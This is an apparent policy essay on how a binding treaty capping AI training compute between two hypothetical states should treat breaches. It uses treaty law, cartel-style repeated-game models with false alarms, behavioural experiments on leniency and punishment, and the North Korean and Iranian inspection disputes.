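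Reversibility is a particular problem for compute agreements. The Commission's example of a measure that a state cannot fully reverse is failing to give notice of an activity, because the notice has no value once the activity is over. If B withholds its monthly reports until A opens the gate, B can then send them all, but A will have missed the chance to react to them. Training a forbidden model in response would be even harder to undo.

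If B mistakes a false alarm for a breach, its countermeasure has no legal excuse and B becomes the offender. B therefore has reason to respond to what it can prove. If A refuses to let inspectors in, B doesn't have to show that A was training a forbidden model, because the refusal is itself a wrongful act. But B must then keep its response proportionate to the refused inspection, not to the secret training it suspects.

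### How tribunals measure proportionality

The leading case on proportionality is a 1978 aviation dispute between France and the United States, summarised in IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case* (2016). Pan American Airlines planned to fly from the American west coast to Paris via London, where passengers would change to a smaller aircraft. France objected that its aviation agreement with the United States did not allow this, and blocked the service. The United States then moved to stop Air France from flying to Los Angeles at all.

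The arbitrators found that France had broken the agreement and that the American response was not clearly disproportionate. The response was rather more severe economically than the French action, but it concerned the same field and the same routes. They also refused to compare only the two airlines' losses, because the United States had similar agreements with many other countries and so an important principle was at stake. They admitted that their estimate was very approximate, and one of them, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts about the result.

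By that reasoning, B could probably refuse A's inspectors for as long as A refused B's. The Commission considers a response more likely to be proportionate if it is in the same field as the breach or a closely related one, though the law does not require this. B could also argue that the principle matters, since a state that can keep inspectors out once without consequences may do it again. B would find it harder to defend ending all inspections over a single late report.

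### Countermeasures and termination on the Danube

Unlike a state that terminates a treaty, a state that takes a countermeasure accepts that the treaty still binds it. This distinction mattered in a dispute between Hungary and Czechoslovakia over dams on the Danube, which they had agreed in a 1977 treaty to build together.

Hungary stopped work on the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros project in 1989 and then abandoned its part. Czechoslovakia built a substitute on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary declared the treaty terminated, and in October Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into its new works. The International Court of Justice found both sides in breach in *Case concerning Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997).

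The Court accepted that Hungary had broken the treaty without justification, but held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river was not a lawful countermeasure. The diversion was out of proportion to the injury because it took control of a shared resource and deprived Hungary of its fair share. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether the diversion was also irreversible.

In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Judgment)*, the International Court of Justice also rejected Hungary's termination of the treaty. The Court held that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only by diverting the water, five months after Hungary's notice, and not by building the works. Hungary had also weakened its claim by breaking the treaty first. The Court therefore treated the treaty as still in force, although neither side had followed it for years.

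If A declares a new data centre with 100,000 H100s, B may be convinced that A intends to exceed the limit, but A has done nothing wrong yet. B would have to wait for the breach, which it might not see, since a compute breach is far harder to notice than a river diversion. Treaties on compute therefore benefit from duties that a party planning to exceed the limit would have to break early and visibly, such as a duty to declare chips before switching them on. B would also benefit from admitting A's inspectors on time, so that A can't answer a complaint by pointing to B's own record.

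### If the agreement is not legally binding

These rules would not apply if A and B signed a political commitment instead of a treaty. The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements governed by international law, which excludes the voluntary White House accord and probably the oral understanding reached in Shenzhen. Under a political commitment, either side could stop complying without a material breach by the other. B could stop reporting the day after A filed a late report, without giving three months' notice, and A could object politically but would have no legal claim.

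B would also lose a legal excuse for breaking a binding obligation elsewhere, for example by withholding money it owed A under another treaty, because A's failure would not be unlawful. B could respond only with retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that violate no obligation. The Commission's examples include embargoes, limits on diplomatic contact and the end of voluntary aid.

Retorsion is also available under a binding treaty, and in AI it could be the strongest response. If no trade agreement obliges B to sell chips to A, B may stop selling them after even a minor breach, without meeting the limits on countermeasures. A rule on material breach thus makes it harder for states to leave the treaty hastily, but it doesn't prevent a state that controls chip exports from reacting severely. A would have to negotiate protection against this in the treaty text.

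### A clause for A and B

Article 60 gives way to any provision in the treaty that applies in the event of a breach. A and B can therefore write their own definition, for example:

> 1. A party commits a material breach only if it:
>
> (a) carries out or allows a training run above 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or a second run above 10^26 FLOP within two years;
>
> (b) fails to declare chips equivalent to 10,000 H100s or more, at one site or several;
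>
> (c) keeps inspectors out of a site for more than ten days after the deadline for admitting them;
>
> (d) repudiates this treaty; or
>
> (e) commits any other breach that prevents the other party from checking compliance with the training limit.
>
> 2. The other party may then suspend all or part of this treaty, or terminate it, 21 days after giving written notice of the breach and the evidence for it.
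>
> 3. A party does not lose this right by continuing to perform the treaty.

The word "only" prevents B from falling back on the broader wording of Article 60. The notice period is shorter than the 29 days that the largest site in the examples needs for a forbidden run, and the last paragraph removes the penalty for patience under Article 45. The effect on the five incidents would be as follows:

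| Incident | Material under Article 60 alone? | Material under the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Report ten days late | Arguable on the wording | No |
| Chips undercounted by 2% at one site | Arguable on the wording | No |
| Inspectors kept out for three weeks | Probably | Yes |
| 20,000 chips undeclared | Probably | Yes |
| Run 5% over the limit | Yes on the wording, doubtful on the commentary | No, if it is the first in two years |

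The clause combines a list with a general formula because each has a weakness. When the Commission debated its own definition, one member found the proposed examples arbitrary and preferred a formula that was less precise but gave better guidance, according to a United Nations record. A list alone would miss methods of cheating that its drafters had not foreseen, such as tampering with power meters, while a formula alone would return A and B to the argument over what "essential" means. Item (e) brings back some of that argument. If A omits one report on its largest site, B can say it could not check a whole month, and A can reply that B could have requested an inspection.

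A party can also exploit fixed limits by staying just below them. Party A could keep inspectors waiting for nine days every time, which would give its staff plenty of time to delete logs. Lowering the limit to two days would prevent some of that, but it would also make an ordinary safety closure a ground for ending the treaty.

The item on undeclared chips is the least satisfactory, because an honest 2% undercount across all of A's data centres would also be a material breach. If the threshold were raised to 30,000, that error would no longer count as a material breach, but neither would the secret cluster of 20,000. A better draft would set a higher threshold for miscounts at declared sites, where inspectors can recount the chips, and keep the lower one for sites that A never declared.

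## The case against ending an agreement over minor breaches

The draft clause stops B from ending the treaty over a late report or a small miscount. B might object that A promised to report on time and should bear the consequences if it doesn't. The argument for restraint has four premises:

1. Honest parties often make errors, so a treaty that ended after any breach would soon end by accident.
2. Ending the treaty also ends the inspections.
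3. A will not believe a threat that is far out of proportion to the offence.
4. A low bar gives a pretext to a party that already wants to leave.

There are good objections to each premise, and some of them limit how far the argument reaches.

### Errors by honest parties

At a 1% error rate, about 24 of the two states' 2,400 reports a year would be late or wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of an error-free year is 0.99^2400, or about 3 in 100 billion. Even the first month's 200 reports have only a 13% chance of being error-free.

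The 1% error rate is an assumption, because nobody has run a treaty like this one. The real rate could be lower, since software that already meters the chips for billing could probably fill in most of a report correctly. But even at one error in 1,000 reports, the chance of a year without errors is only about 9%. The rate would have to fall to about one in 3,500 for an even chance.

Errors may also come in clusters. One software fault could spoil all 100 of A's reports for a month. If every error came in a batch like that, an average of 24 errors a year would mean one bad month about every four years. The treaty would last longer than if errors were independent, but a software fault would still end it.

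A more serious objection is that a strict rule might reduce errors, because A would hire more staff and check its figures twice if the treaty depended on every report. But a strict rule would also discourage corrections. An official who found a mistake in last month's report would have to choose between admitting a breach that could end the treaty and keeping quiet. South Korea's decision to report its own laser experiments counted in its favour at the IAEA. South Korea would have had much less reason to report them under a rule that punished every omission in the same way. B relies on A's reports for much of what it knows, so it has a strong interest in making it safe for A to correct them.

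### What B loses along with the treaty

If B ended the agreement over a minor breach by A, B would lose its inspectors, A's reports and the right to request challenge inspections. A would also be free of the training limit immediately. A fine would leave the inspectors in place.

If B ended the agreement, it would still know roughly where A's largest data centres were, but much less about what ran in them. Baker and colleagues think a state may be able to carry out intelligence work without the other side's agreement, and satellites would still detect large buildings. However, network taps, power meters inside data centres and organised staff interviews all need A's cooperation.

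Inspections can also do harm if A has learned to show inspectors only what it wants them to see. B may then gain false confidence and keep to a limit that A ignores, and B would be better off without such a treaty. This is a reason to end an agreement over a core breach, but not over a minor one, which by definition leaves the ability to check intact. In practice, however, B may have to respond before it knows which kind of breach it has found.

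### Whether A would believe the threat

Suppose state B announces that any late report will end its treaty with state A, and A's next report arrives ten days late. B must either give up everything it gains from the treaty or ignore its own threat, and A can guess that B will ignore it. Once B has backed down, A may also doubt B's threat over a more serious breach, such as a hidden cluster.

States can make such threats more believable by giving domestic groups a reason to insist on them. *The Credibility Imperative*, an article about the World Trade Organization, argues that trade retaliation does this by giving interest groups an incentive to watch for violations and make sure their government follows through.

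B would have such groups too. Its AI companies might want to train models above the limit, so they would read A's filings closely and press B to act on any fault. That would make B's threat more credible. But the companies would press just as hard over a trivial fault as over a grave one, because they want the limit to end.

B could instead write automatic termination into the treaty, so that nobody has to decide whether to end it. A would then believe the threat, but the treaty would have an 87% chance of ending in its first month.

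### Pretexts for leaving

If A files 100 reports a month and each has a 1% chance of containing an error, A will make at least one error in 63% of months. If any error were grounds for ending the treaty, a government in B that wanted to leave would rarely have to wait long for an excuse.

A sceptic would say that the excuse hardly matters, because a state that wants to leave can use an exit clause, if the treaty has one, or simply stop complying. On this view, allowing termination over minor breaches would change little except how a state justifies leaving.

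The wording does have some effect, though. If B leaves because of A's breach, it can tell its allies and its own public that A destroyed the treaty. Without that claim, B has to defend the decision on its merits, and ministers who oppose leaving have a better chance of winning the argument. It is hard to say how much this would restrain a determined government. The premise is most plausible when a government is divided or undecided.

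### A model with false alarms

B needs a penalty heavy enough to deter cheating but light enough that a false alarm does not end the agreement. A repeated game, in which the same parties face the same choice repeatedly, can show how these aims conflict.

The theory comes from work on cartels. Cartel members restrict their output to keep the price high, but each is tempted to sell more in secret. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models how a cartel could police itself when demand is uncertain. Each firm sees the market price but not what its rivals produce, so it cannot tell whether a low price means that a rival has cheated or only that demand was weak. The firms respond to a low price with a price war of fixed length and then return to restricting output.

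In the A–B version, B is like a firm that cannot see what its rival does. In each period, say a month, A either complies and gains *c*, or cheats and gains a larger amount, *d*. B sees only whether an alarm goes off, such as a mismatch between a site's power use and its report. The alarm goes off with probability *q* if A has cheated (the detection rate) and with probability *p* if A has complied (the false-alarm rate). After an alarm, the parties suspend the treaty for *T* periods, gain nothing from it during that time, and then resume it. A values a gain in the next period at *δ* (the discount factor) times the same gain now.

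Let V be the total value to A of always complying. A gains c now. With probability 1 − p there is no alarm, and the next period starts from the same position, worth V. With probability p there is a false alarm, and V lies a further T periods away:

V = c + δ(1 − p)V + pδ^(T+1)V

Solving for V gives:

V = c / (1 − δ(1 − p) − pδ^(T+1))

If A cheats once, it gains d − c more in that period, but the chance of a suspension rises from p to q. In today's terms, a suspension costs A δ(1 − δ^T)V. Cheating therefore does not pay as long as:

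d − c ≤ δ(q − p)(1 − δ^T)V

Suppose that c = 1, d = 3, δ = 0.95, p = 0.05 and q = 0.6. The extra gain from cheating is then 2, and the results for different lengths of suspension are:

| Length of suspension | Value of complying (V) | Largest extra gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 periods | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 periods | 16.5 | 1.9 |
| 6 periods | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| 12 periods | 13.9 | 3.3 |
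| 24 periods | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| Permanent termination | 10.3 | 5.4 |

The shortest suspension that deters A lasts six periods and keeps V near 16. Termination also deters A, but it lowers V to about 10.3 because a false alarm ends the treaty after 20 periods on average. A therefore loses more than a third of the treaty's value under termination, which prevents no more cheating than a six-period suspension does.

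These inputs are invented, and a discount factor of 0.95 a month describes a very impatient government, one that values a gain a year away at only 54% of the same gain today. At 0.99, a five-month suspension deters A and gives a V of about 80, compared with about 17 under termination. A more patient government therefore loses far more if a false alarm ends the treaty.

When the condition holds, A never cheats, so every suspension in the model follows a false alarm. Both parties can work this out, and both would gain by calling the suspension off. But if they always did this, A would have no reason to comply. B therefore has to punish a party it believes is innocent, which would be hard to explain to a parliament. If B's payoffs are the same as A's, B loses about 4.2 from a six-period suspension and 10.3 from termination, so its threat to suspend is more credible than a threat to terminate.

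### Which alarms should count

In the same model, suppose B treats any late or incorrect report as the alarm. A makes an honest error in 63% of months, so p is 0.63. If cheating always produces at least one bad report, q is 1. Under permanent termination, V is then only about 1.5, and the threat deters cheating only when the extra gain is no more than about 0.5. Threatening to end the treaty over trivial breaches therefore fails to deter cheating for larger gains, because the treaty will probably end soon whatever A does.

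Termination can be the better choice when the evidence is stronger. Suppose B waits for proof that lowers the false-alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 50%. Termination then leaves V at 16.8, slightly more than the six-period suspension does on the weaker evidence, and it deters extra gains of up to 7.8. To deter a gain of only 2, a five-period suspension on the stronger evidence would be better still, because it leaves V at about 19.2. But if the temptation is large, B may need termination, and good evidence keeps the loss in V acceptable. The case for tolerance therefore applies when the evidence is of a kind that an honest party often produces.

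### If one violation brings a lasting advantage

At the original alarm rates, termination fails to deter A if the extra gain from cheating exceeds about 5.4. No suspension can last longer than termination, so above that level A will cheat however long a suspension the treaty sets.

A forbidden training run could easily be worth that much, because A keeps the model after the treaty ends. Suppose the model brings A an extra 0.3 every month from then on, less than a third of what A gains from a month of compliance. Those gains are worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.95) = 6 today, which is already too much.

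This is a strong objection to relying on mild penalties for breaches of the training limit, but it does not justify harsh penalties for late reports. B would gain more from better checks. Termination would deter extra gains of up to 9.4 if the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 1% and detection stayed at 60%, or up to 8.3 if detection rose to 90% and false alarms stayed at 5%. B could also threaten losses outside the treaty, such as an end to chip sales, which would leave A worse off than the payoff of zero assumed in the model.

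Nobody knows the real values of p and q for compute inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten assess whether the checking methods are technically feasible but don't examine the institutions that would penalise violations. Treaty drafters would need to consider both, because the right penalty depends on how reliable the checks are.

### An experiment on leniency

In a laboratory, researchers can set the error rate and observe how people respond. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) recruited 384 paid volunteers at Harvard to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player could either pay a cost to give the partner a larger benefit or keep the money. The benefit was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times the cost, depending on the session. After every round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing.

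In the main sessions, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Players knew this rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own choice, but not when it had reversed their partner's. A player who saw a defection therefore couldn't tell whether it was deliberate, much as B can't tell why a report is late.

When the benefit was at least twice the cost, players cooperated 49–61% of the time, compared with 32% at the lowest benefit. They were also patient after a partner's first defection. At the highest benefit, they continued to cooperate 66% of the time after seeing one, compared with 42% in sessions without errors. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the defection was a mistake.

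Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies the players had used and simulated how much each strategy would earn against that mix. The strategy closest to ending a treaty after one breach is "Grim", in which a player stops cooperating for good after any defection.

| Strategy | Payoff if benefit is 4 times the cost | 2 times | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish once after two defections in a row | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.5 |
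| Stop for good after three bad rounds in a row | 29.2 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Punish once after each defection | 29.0 | 8.7 | 2.4 |
| Stop for good after one defection (Grim) | 24.0 | 8.4 | 3.0 |
| Never cooperate | 21.0 | 8.5 | 3.7 |

When the benefit of cooperating was highest, Grim earned 19% less than the best strategy that players used. But players who stopped cooperating for good after three bad rounds did almost as well as the most forgiving players. The experiment therefore supports waiting before ending cooperation, rather than never ending it. When cooperation was worth little, lenient players did badly and those who never cooperated earned the most. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, records one successful repeat of the study.

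### An experiment on severity

A second experiment, reported by Ambrus and Greiner (2012) in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, gives less support for tolerance. They put 339 students at the University of New South Wales into groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a student received 20 tokens and either kept them all or gave them all to the group. Each contribution earned all three members 10 points, so a student earned 30 points if everyone gave and 20 if nobody did.

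In half of the sessions, there was a 10% chance that a student's contribution would appear to the others as "no contribution". Some groups had no means of punishment. In others, students could pay to reduce another member's income by three points ("regular" punishment) or six points ("strong" punishment) for each point spent.

| | No punishment | Regular | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, accurate records | 5.59 | 12.40 | 17.61 |
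| Average contribution, unreliable records | 4.04 | 9.60 | 16.04 |
| Net earnings, accurate records | 22.80 | 23.66 | 25.45 |
| Net earnings, unreliable records | 22.02 | 19.10 | 23.48 |

When records were accurate, earnings rose with the severity of punishment. When records were unreliable, groups with regular punishment earned the least, even though they contributed more than twice as much as groups without punishment. They spent too much on punishing one another, and students who were punished despite having contributed were less likely to contribute in the next round. It is somewhat uncertain whether these groups really earned less than groups without punishment, because the difference was statistically significant in Ambrus and Greiner's regression but not in their simpler comparison of group averages.

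Strong punishment produced far more cooperation than no punishment, and about the same earnings. A supporter of strict enforcement could fairly cite this result, since it suggests that a moderate penalty may be the worst choice when records are unreliable. However, even under the strongest penalty, the students played the next round with the same partners and the same records, so the experiment is closer to a test of fines than of termination.

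Who decides on the punishment also seems to matter. In a later experiment, Ambrus and Greiner (2015), in *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, let group members punish someone only by majority vote. Cooperation and earnings were higher than when individuals punished one another, even with unreliable records, mainly because voting curbed the punishment of people who had contributed. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (2016) found that central punishment also avoided such punishment but did not increase cooperation. A two-party treaty can't use a majority vote, so A and B would need an outsider to decide.

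### From students to states

The experiments show that people often respond badly to uncertain evidence, even when they know the exact error rate. But the experiments can't show how often A would file a false report, or whether B's cabinet would end a treaty over one.

The players had little at stake. The Harvard volunteers earned $22 on average and typically took 1.3 seconds to make a decision. A government has weeks to decide, with lawyers and inspectors to help, and it can ask the other side for an explanation, which the players couldn't. That probably makes governments less likely to punish an honest error. But ministers, unlike the anonymous players, have rivals and voters who may call patience weakness.

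A player who cheated also gained only a few points, started the next round with the same options as before, and could not permanently weaken the partner with one defection. The laboratory results therefore provide very little evidence about the case in which a single forbidden run gives A a lasting lead and termination fails to deter.

### Many small violations

If B overlooks small breaches, A may commit more of them. In the game that Fudenberg and colleagues studied, a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting can exploit a partner who punishes only after two defections in a row. No one in the main sessions seems to have discovered this strategy, but a government whose lawyers study the agreement might.

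One answer is to count bad reports. At a 1% error rate, A makes about 12 honest errors a year. If the treaty requires an investigation once a party reaches 24 bad reports in a year, an honest A would be investigated about once in 700 years. If A added 12 deliberate failures to its honest errors, it would be investigated in roughly half of all years.

A could still use its 12 deliberate failures to withhold every monthly report on a single site with 100,000 H100s, which would hide enough time for a dozen forbidden runs. The treaty therefore also needs to count bad reports from each site separately. If three bad reports from one site in a year led to an investigation, honest errors would cause one about every 24 years across all 200 sites. Both figures assume that errors are independent, so a software fault that spoiled a whole month's reports should count as one error.

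Late reports and undeclared chips also need separate totals. The draft clause already adds up undeclared chips across sites, but it has no total for late reports. Two states that wanted to tolerate single lapses would have to add one.

A fixed limit on the number of violations lets a party commit violations up to that limit without penalty. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest that the enforcing states could apply a partial penalty, or apply a penalty with some probability, so that a party can't commit many doubtful violations that together amount to a serious one.

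In the model, A loses about 4 from a six-period suspension. If A gains 0.1 from a deliberate late report, a 1-in-40 chance of that suspension cancels the gain. But B can't tell deliberate lateness from honest error, so each of A's 12 honest errors a year would carry the same risk. Even if A never filed late on purpose, it would have about a one-in-four chance of being suspended each year.

A fixed penalty of 0.1 for every bad report would deter A as well as a lottery that sometimes suspends the treaty. An honest A would lose the same amount on average under either, about 1.2 a year, or a tenth of what it gains from complying. The fixed penalty would also keep inspections running and be easier for B to defend, because under a lottery B would have to explain why the ninth late report suspended the treaty when the first eight did not.

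Trade agreements offer a precedent for fixed penalties. *The optimal design of international trade institutions* models escape clauses, which let a country temporarily depart from its obligations when political pressure at home is unusually high, if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. In the model, these clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable. A and B could likewise agree that each late report entitles the other side to one additional inspection.

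The penalty must be high enough that State A does not treat lateness as routine. Such penalties suit only breaches that hide very little. State A might gain more from a forbidden training run than it would lose under any penalty the two states would have agreed on, so it should never be able to keep inspectors out by accepting a penalty.

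## When a reporting or inspection failure is a core breach

The case for tolerating procedural breaches is strong for a late report but weaker when a state locks inspectors out.

### Why checks matter as much as limits

B keeps its training runs below 10^26 FLOP because it expects A to do the same and can check that it does. Baker and colleagues argue that without such checks, states may refuse to limit their AI work at all, because a state that held back alone could fall behind its rivals and be little safer. For example, if A secretly built an insecure system that helped terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, B's restraint would not protect B.

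When A blocks a check, B loses part of what it received in exchange for its restraint, whatever A's reason. A may be hiding a forbidden run or only a trade secret, but B knows equally little about the site either way. A party that is hiding a forbidden run will prefer a blocked inspection to a failed one, as long as blocking has milder consequences. If this is right, some procedural breaches have to count as core breaches, because otherwise every violator could commit a lesser offence instead.

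The argument is even stronger for an agreement that requires only reports and access, because the parties get nothing else from it. A state that withholds both has in effect left the agreement. For agreements that also set a limit, a similar view comes from the International Law Commission, which accepted in 1966 that a party may regard an ancillary provision as essential. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further by banning research that would endanger verification, as well as research that leads towards superintelligence. Under that draft, an engineer who worked out how to evade the monitoring equipment could be doing banned research without training any model.

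States sometimes accept bans they can't check. Many joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 even though it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union then ran a large secret weapons programme, so the example is weak support for unverified bans. B also keeps some assurance after a single blocked visit, because it can still visit A's other 99 data centres and it has satellites and spies. How much assurance B loses depends on which site A closes and for how long, so the argument covers only some procedural breaches.

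### How much a refusal should cost

Suppose A would lose 10 if inspectors proved that it had carried out a forbidden run, and that an inspection would find the run 60% of the time. If A is guilty, it loses 6 on average by admitting the inspectors, so it refuses if the penalty for refusing is only 2. To deter refusal, the penalty has to be at least 6, plus whatever A gains from having more time to finish the run or clean up after it. The penalty should therefore rise the longer A keeps inspectors out.

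An innocent A weighs the penalty for refusing an inspection against the secrets it would expose. If those secrets are worth 1, A admits the inspectors whether the penalty is 2 or 6. If they are worth 8, A refuses either way and incurs a penalty meant for cheats. B can make inspection less harmful to an innocent party by offering ways of checking that expose less. Changing the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because any level low enough to spare an innocent party also suits a guilty one.

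### What a refusal proves

Baker and colleagues offer two options for when A refuses an inspection. Under the first, a presumption taken from nuclear non-proliferation, B treats A as though it had carried out a forbidden run unless A shows otherwise. The second defines the refusal itself as a violation, so B has to show only that A refused access.

The presumption is riskier because it can be wrong about what happened inside. Suppose that a party with a forbidden run to hide refuses inspectors 80% of the time. The chance that a refusing party is guilty then depends on how likely its guilt was beforehand and on how often innocent parties refuse:

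| Innocent parties refuse | Chance of guilt if it was 2% beforehand | Chance of guilt if it was 20% beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 8% | 50% |
| 5% of the time | 25% | 80% |
| 0.5% of the time | 77% | 98% |

A challenge inspection follows a suspicion, so the right-hand column is probably closer to real cases. But B has to guess the starting figure, and a government that already distrusts A will treat almost any refusal as conclusive.

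One reason an innocent party might refuse an inspection is to protect trade secrets, since a data centre holds models, data and code that a rival state would like to steal. Baker and colleagues accept that careless verification could expose these secrets, and suggest tests that reveal only whether a site complies. Much of the equipment for such tests still needs development, so a company's fear of theft would be reasonable for some years. That fear justifies disputing what inspectors may see or copy, but not refusing them entry.

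Military secrecy is harder to accommodate, because A may not want foreigners to learn even a building's layout. But if the treaty exempted military sites, A could carry out a forbidden run at one without being inspected. Safety is the easiest reason to deal with. A leak or fire can close a hall for days, but A can show evidence of it, and the reason no longer applies once the repair is finished.

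All three reasons are weaker for a limited check than for a full one. An innocent A that turns inspectors away from its machine halls might still let them read the power meter and seal a copy of the logs. If A refuses that too, B's position moves from the upper rows of the table towards the bottom one. Refusing both is therefore much stronger evidence of guilt than refusing the full check alone. Even so, at a starting figure of 2%, if B treated every party that refused both as guilty, it would be wrong about nearly one in four.

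### North Korea's first declaration

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and had 18 months to bring an inspection agreement with the IAEA into force. It did so in April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). It filed its first declaration on 4 May. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had extracted all of it from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

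Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste, which should have matched. From July 1992, the results contradicted North Korea's declaration. They suggested that the country had carried out several operations and had more plutonium than it had declared, but they couldn't show whether the difference was grams or kilograms. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told the UN Security Council that reporting errors were common and that closer investigation normally cleared them up (IAEA, 1993). Investigation had resolved some minor discrepancies in North Korea too, but not these.

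Waste was the best remaining evidence. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials visit two suspected sites. One was unrelated to nuclear work, and the IAEA dropped it. North Korea described the other as a one-storey building, but satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed a second likely waste store being covered with earth, trees and shrubs.

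The IAEA first asked informally to see both sites, because Blix thought North Korea would find that easier to accept. On 9 February 1993 it formally requested a special inspection, its first such request for an undeclared site. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using another country's intelligence. Blix replied that a military label did not exempt a site. He had already said that inspectors wanted to see only the space under the building's floor. In March he offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, provided inspectors could still take samples. North Korea, which by then had announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, refused to discuss special inspections at all.

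On 1 April 1993, the IAEA Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons (*Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993). The Director General had based the charge of non-compliance on North Korea's denial of access to information and sites. Neither finding stated that North Korea had diverted anything. The Board's wording is closer to Baker and colleagues' option of treating the refusal itself as the violation than to the presumption they attribute to nuclear practice.

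In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor so hastily and in such disorder that, according to Fischer, nobody could realistically use it to reconstruct the reactor's history. That history would have helped show whether North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. At the end of 1995 the IAEA still could not confirm that North Korea's first declaration was complete.

The refusal also served North Korea fairly well. The Security Council only invited it to comply. Under a deal with the United States in October 1994, North Korea froze its programme and accepted inspection of the freeze, in return for a promise of two reactors worth about $4 billion. Inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the two suspected waste stores. In Fischer's reading, Washington decided that it could accept uncertainty about past plutonium production but not further production.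 The bargain may have been sensible. It also suggests that a core breach doesn't have to end all inspections, and that a state can benefit from refusing if the other side fears the alternatives more.

### Iran from 2021 to June 2025

Iran reduced inspectors' access in stages. In a 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, it had accepted extra monitoring, including daily access to its enrichment plants on request and checks on the production of parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to abandon its own commitments the next year. On 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether, along with the Additional Protocol. In June 2022 it had the IAEA's surveillance equipment under the deal removed.

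The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that inspectors still visited the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in late May 2025. The IAEA could also still estimate Iran's stock of enriched uranium, at about 9,250 kg, and only a small part of that figure relied on Iran's own estimates. But it no longer knew how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran had made or held, or how much heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It had lost continuity of knowledge, the inspectors' term for an unbroken record from one check to the next, and said it would not be able to restore that record.

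The equivalent under the A–B treaty would be four years without any record of A's chip deliveries. B's inspectors could count the chips in every building they entered but couldn't show that A had no chips elsewhere.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), bases the finding on Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over nuclear material at undeclared locations. The finding does not rest on the lost monitoring, presumably because most of that monitoring came from the 2015 deal and not from Iran's safeguards agreement. Parties to a compute agreement could avoid this mismatch by putting any monitoring they consider essential into the binding text.

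The undeclared locations were an older problem. The IAEA (2025) reports that inspectors visited three of them in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each. Iran had extensively cleaned up a fourth. The IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare material and activities at three of the four. It could not determine whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared stocks or still held it outside inspection. Iran had stored material or contaminated equipment at one site, Turquzabad, until 2018, and the IAEA didn't know where the items had gone.

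In its reply, which the IAEA circulated, Iran blamed the particles on sabotage and pointed out that inspectors were monitoring its uranium enriched to 60%. The Board had passed five earlier resolutions on Iran's cooperation, so it is very unlikely to have acted hastily. As in 1993, the Board added that the IAEA could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but did not say that any had.

### When refusal has a better excuse

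Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the day after the vote, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, so Iran was not solely responsible for the first weeks without inspections. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In February 2026 it said normal inspections were impracticable and inconsistent with its essential security.

A state whose nuclear sites have just come under attack has an obvious reason to fear that inspection data will help the next attack. The IAEA tried to separate that fear from the duty to cooperate. It offered to examine the design information for one enrichment plant in Tehran instead of at the plant, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). In June it still did not know exactly where the plant was. Thirteen declared facilities had escaped the 2025 attacks, yet in the months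 before the report inspectors had entered only the units at Bushehr, a power station. Bomb damage can't explain that, although fear of another attack might. (The United States and Israel did attack again in late February.)

By then the IAEA could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was, including about 441 kg enriched to as much as 60%. In June 2026 the Board recorded that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance in 12 months. Its resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), did not decide when to send the Security Council the formal report on the 2025 finding, though UN sanctions had meanwhile returned through a separate process.

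### A test for grave procedural breaches

The two cases suggest five things to ask about a reporting or inspection failure:

- How long did it last?
- How much did it cover?
- How often has the party done it?
- Did the party refuse another way of checking?
- Did anyone lose information that nobody can reconstruct?

A and B could argue over the five factors, each stressing the ones that suit it. The first three, however, combine into a single quantity, the amount of computation that B could not observe. This is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the length of the failure, summed over every failure in the past year. The other two, refusal and lost information, determine whether B can still find out what happened.

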